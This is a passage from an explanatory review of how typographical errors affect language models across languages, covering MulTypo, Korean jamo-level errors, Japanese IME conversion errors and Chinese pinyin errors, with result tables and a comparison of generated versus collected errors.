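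Zhao and colleagues asked at least 15 people per language to judge whether the typos in 30 sentences looked natural. MulTypo had altered half of the sentences, and a random generator that ignores the keyboard had altered the rest. For English, people judged an average of 10.0 of MulTypo's 15 sentences natural, compared with 4.8 of the random generator's 15. MulTypo scored significantly higher in all of the 12 languages except Arabic, where it scored 6.0 and the random generator 6.6.

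The instructions probably favoured MulTypo. They defined natural typos as mistakes people might make on a physical keyboard and gave adjacent keys as an example, so participants knew to look for the pattern that MulTypo follows. The test also included no sentences with real typos for comparison, so we don't know how high those would have scored.

### How 18 models coped with MulTypo

Zhao and colleagues tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. They set the typo rate, measured in typos per word, to 10%, 40% or 70%.

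The damage depended on the task. When models judged whether one sentence follows from another, Qwen's score hardly changed at an error rate of 10%, and even OLMo, which was trained mainly on English, lost less than 10 points at 70%. On school maths problems, Qwen's accuracy fell from about 40% to 27% at the highest error rate.

Larger models were usually more robust. At a typo rate of 10%, the smallest Gemma model lost 9.9% of its clean score, the middle one 5.7% and the largest 3.7%, while the Qwen models lost 5.7%, 8.2% and 5.7%, in the same order. Neither instruction training nor adding more worked examples to the prompt made the models more robust, though instruction training did raise scores on clean text.

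The next table gives the loss by language at a typo rate of 10%, as a share of the clean score. Negative values mean that the score improved.

| Language | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2.0% | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| German | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| French | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| Greek | −0.2% | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| Russian | 11.9% | 4.7% | 15.8% |
| Arabic | 9.7% | 5.5% | 6.9% |
| Hindi | 9.4% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
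| Bengali | 10.6% | 17.5% | 5.9% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models are most robust in English and do better in languages with the Latin alphabet than in others. The conclusion about English holds for Gemma and OLMo, but Qwen had smaller losses in four of the eight languages than in English. The averages also cover different tasks for different languages. The Greek figures, for example, leave out the maths problems, on which typos do the most harm.

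### Are random edits too harsh a test?

Zhao and colleagues also compared MulTypo with the random generator and with real edits from Wikipedia's history, which they inserted into the test questions. The table gives the scores of one Gemma model with 4 billion parameters, averaged over English, German, French and Hindi.

| Task | Random, 10% | Wikipedia, 10% | MulTypo, 10% | Random, 40% | Wikipedia, 40% | MulTypo, 40% |
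|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 56.3 | 57.7 | 55.8 | 48.8 | 50.2 | 49.3 |
| Reading comprehension | 74.8 | 73.1 | 76.6 | 63.2 | 63.6 | 64.9 |
| Knowledge questions | 35.7 | 37.8 | 43.4 | 33.2 | 33.9 | 37.5 |
| School maths | 46.9 | 53.3 | 53.8 | 26.0 | 36.2 | 42.7 |
| Translation | 35.5 | 35.2 | 35.4 | 30.2 | 28.1 | 31.4 |

With the 70% rate included, MulTypo's typos were the mildest in 12 of 15 comparisons. A test with random edits can therefore make a model look more fragile than it would with ordinary typos, especially on maths. Part of that gap may come from changes to numbers. MulTypo doesn't change numbers, but Zhao and colleagues don't say whether the random generator does. If it does, some of its edits changed the correct answer.

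The choice of generator matters less on other tasks. In a separate test with a Qwen model, the difference between MulTypo and random typos was statistically significant at every typo rate for reading comprehension and maths, only at 70% for translation, and at no rate for the other two tasks.

Real errors sometimes harm models more than random edits do. The Wikipedia edits lowered the score more than random typos did in 7 of the 15 comparisons, though some of these edits replace a word with another of different meaning, which no model could be expected to undo. Moradi and Samwald's test, described earlier, also found common misspellings more harmful than random edits. A good score on random edits is therefore fairly good evidence that a model can handle slips, but much weaker evidence that it can handle errors of knowledge.

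### Korean: errors inside a character

All of these comparisons assume that one keystroke produces one character. In Korean, each key types a jamo, which is only part of a character (a syllable block). The block 감, as in 감기 (a cold), takes three keystrokes.

| Slip | Keys typed | Result in the benchmark | Edits to visible characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | ㄱ ㅏ ㅁ | 감 | none |
| Neighbouring key | ㄱ ㅓ ㅁ | 검 | one substitution |
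| Missing key | ㄱ ㅏ | 가 | one substitution |
| Swapped keys | ㄱ ㅁ ㅏ | ㄱㅁㅏ | one substitution, two insertions |

Deleting the Korean syllable block 감 removes three keystrokes at once. Replacing it with a random block rarely resembles a typing error, because only 65 of the other 11,171 blocks differ from it in a single part. The family also depends on whether errors are counted in keystrokes or blocks, since a missing keystroke appears on screen as a substituted block.

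*Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* tested four models with 2.4 to 7.8 billion parameters on 35,030 exam questions. A program applied one of five types of error: the three in the table, repeated jamo, or missing spaces. The rate ranged from 5% to 25% of the syllables, or of the spaces when the error was missing spaces. Accuracy fell as the rate rose, by up to 10.0 points for the largest model, EXAONE-7.8B, though missing spaces did almost no harm.

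Swaps did the most harm to this model, but the benchmark probably exaggerates them. A normal Korean keyboard would join the last two jamo in the table into a block, giving ㄱ마, while the benchmark leaves all three separate.

The paper also compared its five types with a collection of 729,755 real Korean errors. Of the errors typed on keyboards, 43.5% involved a missing space, 39.5% a substituted jamo and only 3.9% a swap, though an error can have several labels. Missing spaces were the most common type and the least harmful. EXAONE-7.8B lost an average of 3.1 points when the five types were weighted equally, but about 2.3 when they were weighted by how often people make them.

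The paper then compared several remedies. The table gives accuracy averaged over all five types and all rates, with accuracy on clean text in the first column.

| Model | Clean | Typos, no remedy | Correct first | Warn the model | Reason step by step | Reason if a typo seems likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE-2.4B | 41.9% | 39.7% | 39.4% | 39.9% | 42.7% | 41.9% |
| EXAONE-7.8B | 47.2% | 44.1% | 43.9% | 43.9% | 47.2% | 46.5% |
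| A.X-3.1-Light | 49.5% | 47.2% | 46.2% | 48.0% | 53.6% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 47.0% | 49.5% | 48.5% |

Correcting the text first made every model slightly worse. The corrector often left wrong but valid syllables uncorrected, and it sometimes rewrote heavily damaged text. In one case, a question about accounting information became a question about information.

Step-by-step reasoning gave the highest accuracy, but only EXAONE-7.8B lost less accuracy to typos when it reasoned. Reasoning also raised accuracy on clean text, for example from 50.5% to 53.7% for Qwen3-4B. Typos lowered that model's accuracy by 4.2 points with reasoning and 2.7 points without it.

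The last remedy saves computation by using a simple classifier on the model's internal vectors to switch on reasoning only when a question appears to contain a typo. On a type of error missing from its training, the classifier ranked a question with typos above a clean one 91% to 94% of the time, depending on the model. The method shortened the output by about 37% compared with always reasoning, but it needs access to the model's internals, which commercial services rarely give.

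### Japanese and Chinese: errors in conversion

Japanese typists usually enter the sound of a word in Latin letters, and an input method converts it into Japanese script. A typist who wants 参加 (participation) types *sanka*. Swapping the last two letters gives *sanak*, which the input method may turn into 三亜k, a meaningless string that shares no characters with the intended word. The typist can also type *sanka* correctly but accept the wrong conversion, such as 酸化 (oxidation), which is pronounced the same way.

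Random edits to 参加 would almost never produce either result. Even typing slips can differ from those in English. Baba and Suzuki found that Japanese typists often swap letters two places apart, as in *kotoro* for *tokoro* (place), perhaps because they type each syllable as a unit.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (Mibayashi and Ohshima, 2026) tested 11 models with 0.5 to 20 billion parameters on 384 multiple-choice questions. IME stands for input method editor, the software used to type Japanese. The study aimed to change 10% of the eligible characters or words in each question.

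| Error | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60.9% |
| Swapped Latin letters, then conversion | 56.2% |
| Wrong Latin letter, then conversion | 54.2% |
| Wrong word with the same sound | 60.5% |
| English word typed in Japanese mode | 60.9% |
| Wide versions of Latin letters and digits | 61.0% |

Replacing words with homophones did little harm, even when 現在 (currently) became 原罪 (original sin). Mibayashi and Ohshima suggest that the rest of the question gave the models enough context. The small amount of noise may also explain the result, because the program could only replace words on a prepared list. Similarly, it could only apply the last two errors to Latin letters or digits, which many Japanese questions lack.

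The errors that did the most harm may also be the ones users most often catch. A typist is likely to notice 三亜k and retype it, but 酸化 is a normal word and easy to overlook. Mibayashi and Ohshima did not test any remedies.

Most people who type Chinese on a computer use pinyin, which spells the sound of each character in Latin letters. Someone who means 心情 (mood) types *xinqing*. Adding a *g* makes it *xingqing*, which can produce 性情 (temperament), so an inserted letter becomes a substituted character in the text. Someone who correctly types *shiji* for 实际 (actual) can still choose 世纪 (century) by mistake, which changes both characters.

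To imitate the errors people make when typing Chinese in pinyin, a program that edits visible characters would have to pick the right replacement from thousands. Zhao and colleagues left Chinese out of MulTypo for this reason. A realistic generator would edit the pinyin, convert it to characters, and sometimes choose the wrong word from the list of candidates.

### Generated or collected errors

Generated errors are easier to control than collected ones. A program can apply only deletions, at an exact rate, and record every edit. In collected errors, the families, the rate and the misspelled words all vary together, so it is harder to tell which of them caused a drop in accuracy.

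A program can also misspell any word, while a collection of real errors covers only words that people have already misspelt. Belinkov and Bisk had recorded errors for 65,156 French words but only 1,344 German ones. Because many of those German words were common, they accounted for 37% of the words in the training text, but only about 25% of the words longer than four letters.

Collecting errors is also expensive. *Analysis of English Spelling Errors in a Word-Typing Game* (2016) mentions the annotation costs of crowdsourcing typing logs. Baba and Suzuki's method avoids guessing the intended word because writers correct their own errors, but it captures only the errors they notice.

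Only collected errors can reveal a kind of mistake that the developer didn't think of, such as *Temer* or *puclic*. Collected errors lose some realism when a program inserts them into clean text. Belinkov and Bisk, for example, chose among the recorded misspellings of a word with equal probability, so a rare misspelling appeared as often as a common one.

A collection of real errors that is too small for training can still show how often a generator should use each family. The errors need to come from the same stage of writing as the text the model will handle. For a keyboard app that corrects words as people type, the records by Dhakal and colleagues suggest using mostly substitutions. For a model that reads finished documents, Baba and Suzuki's lists suggest using more deletions, especially of doubled letters, and more substitutions of one vowel for another.
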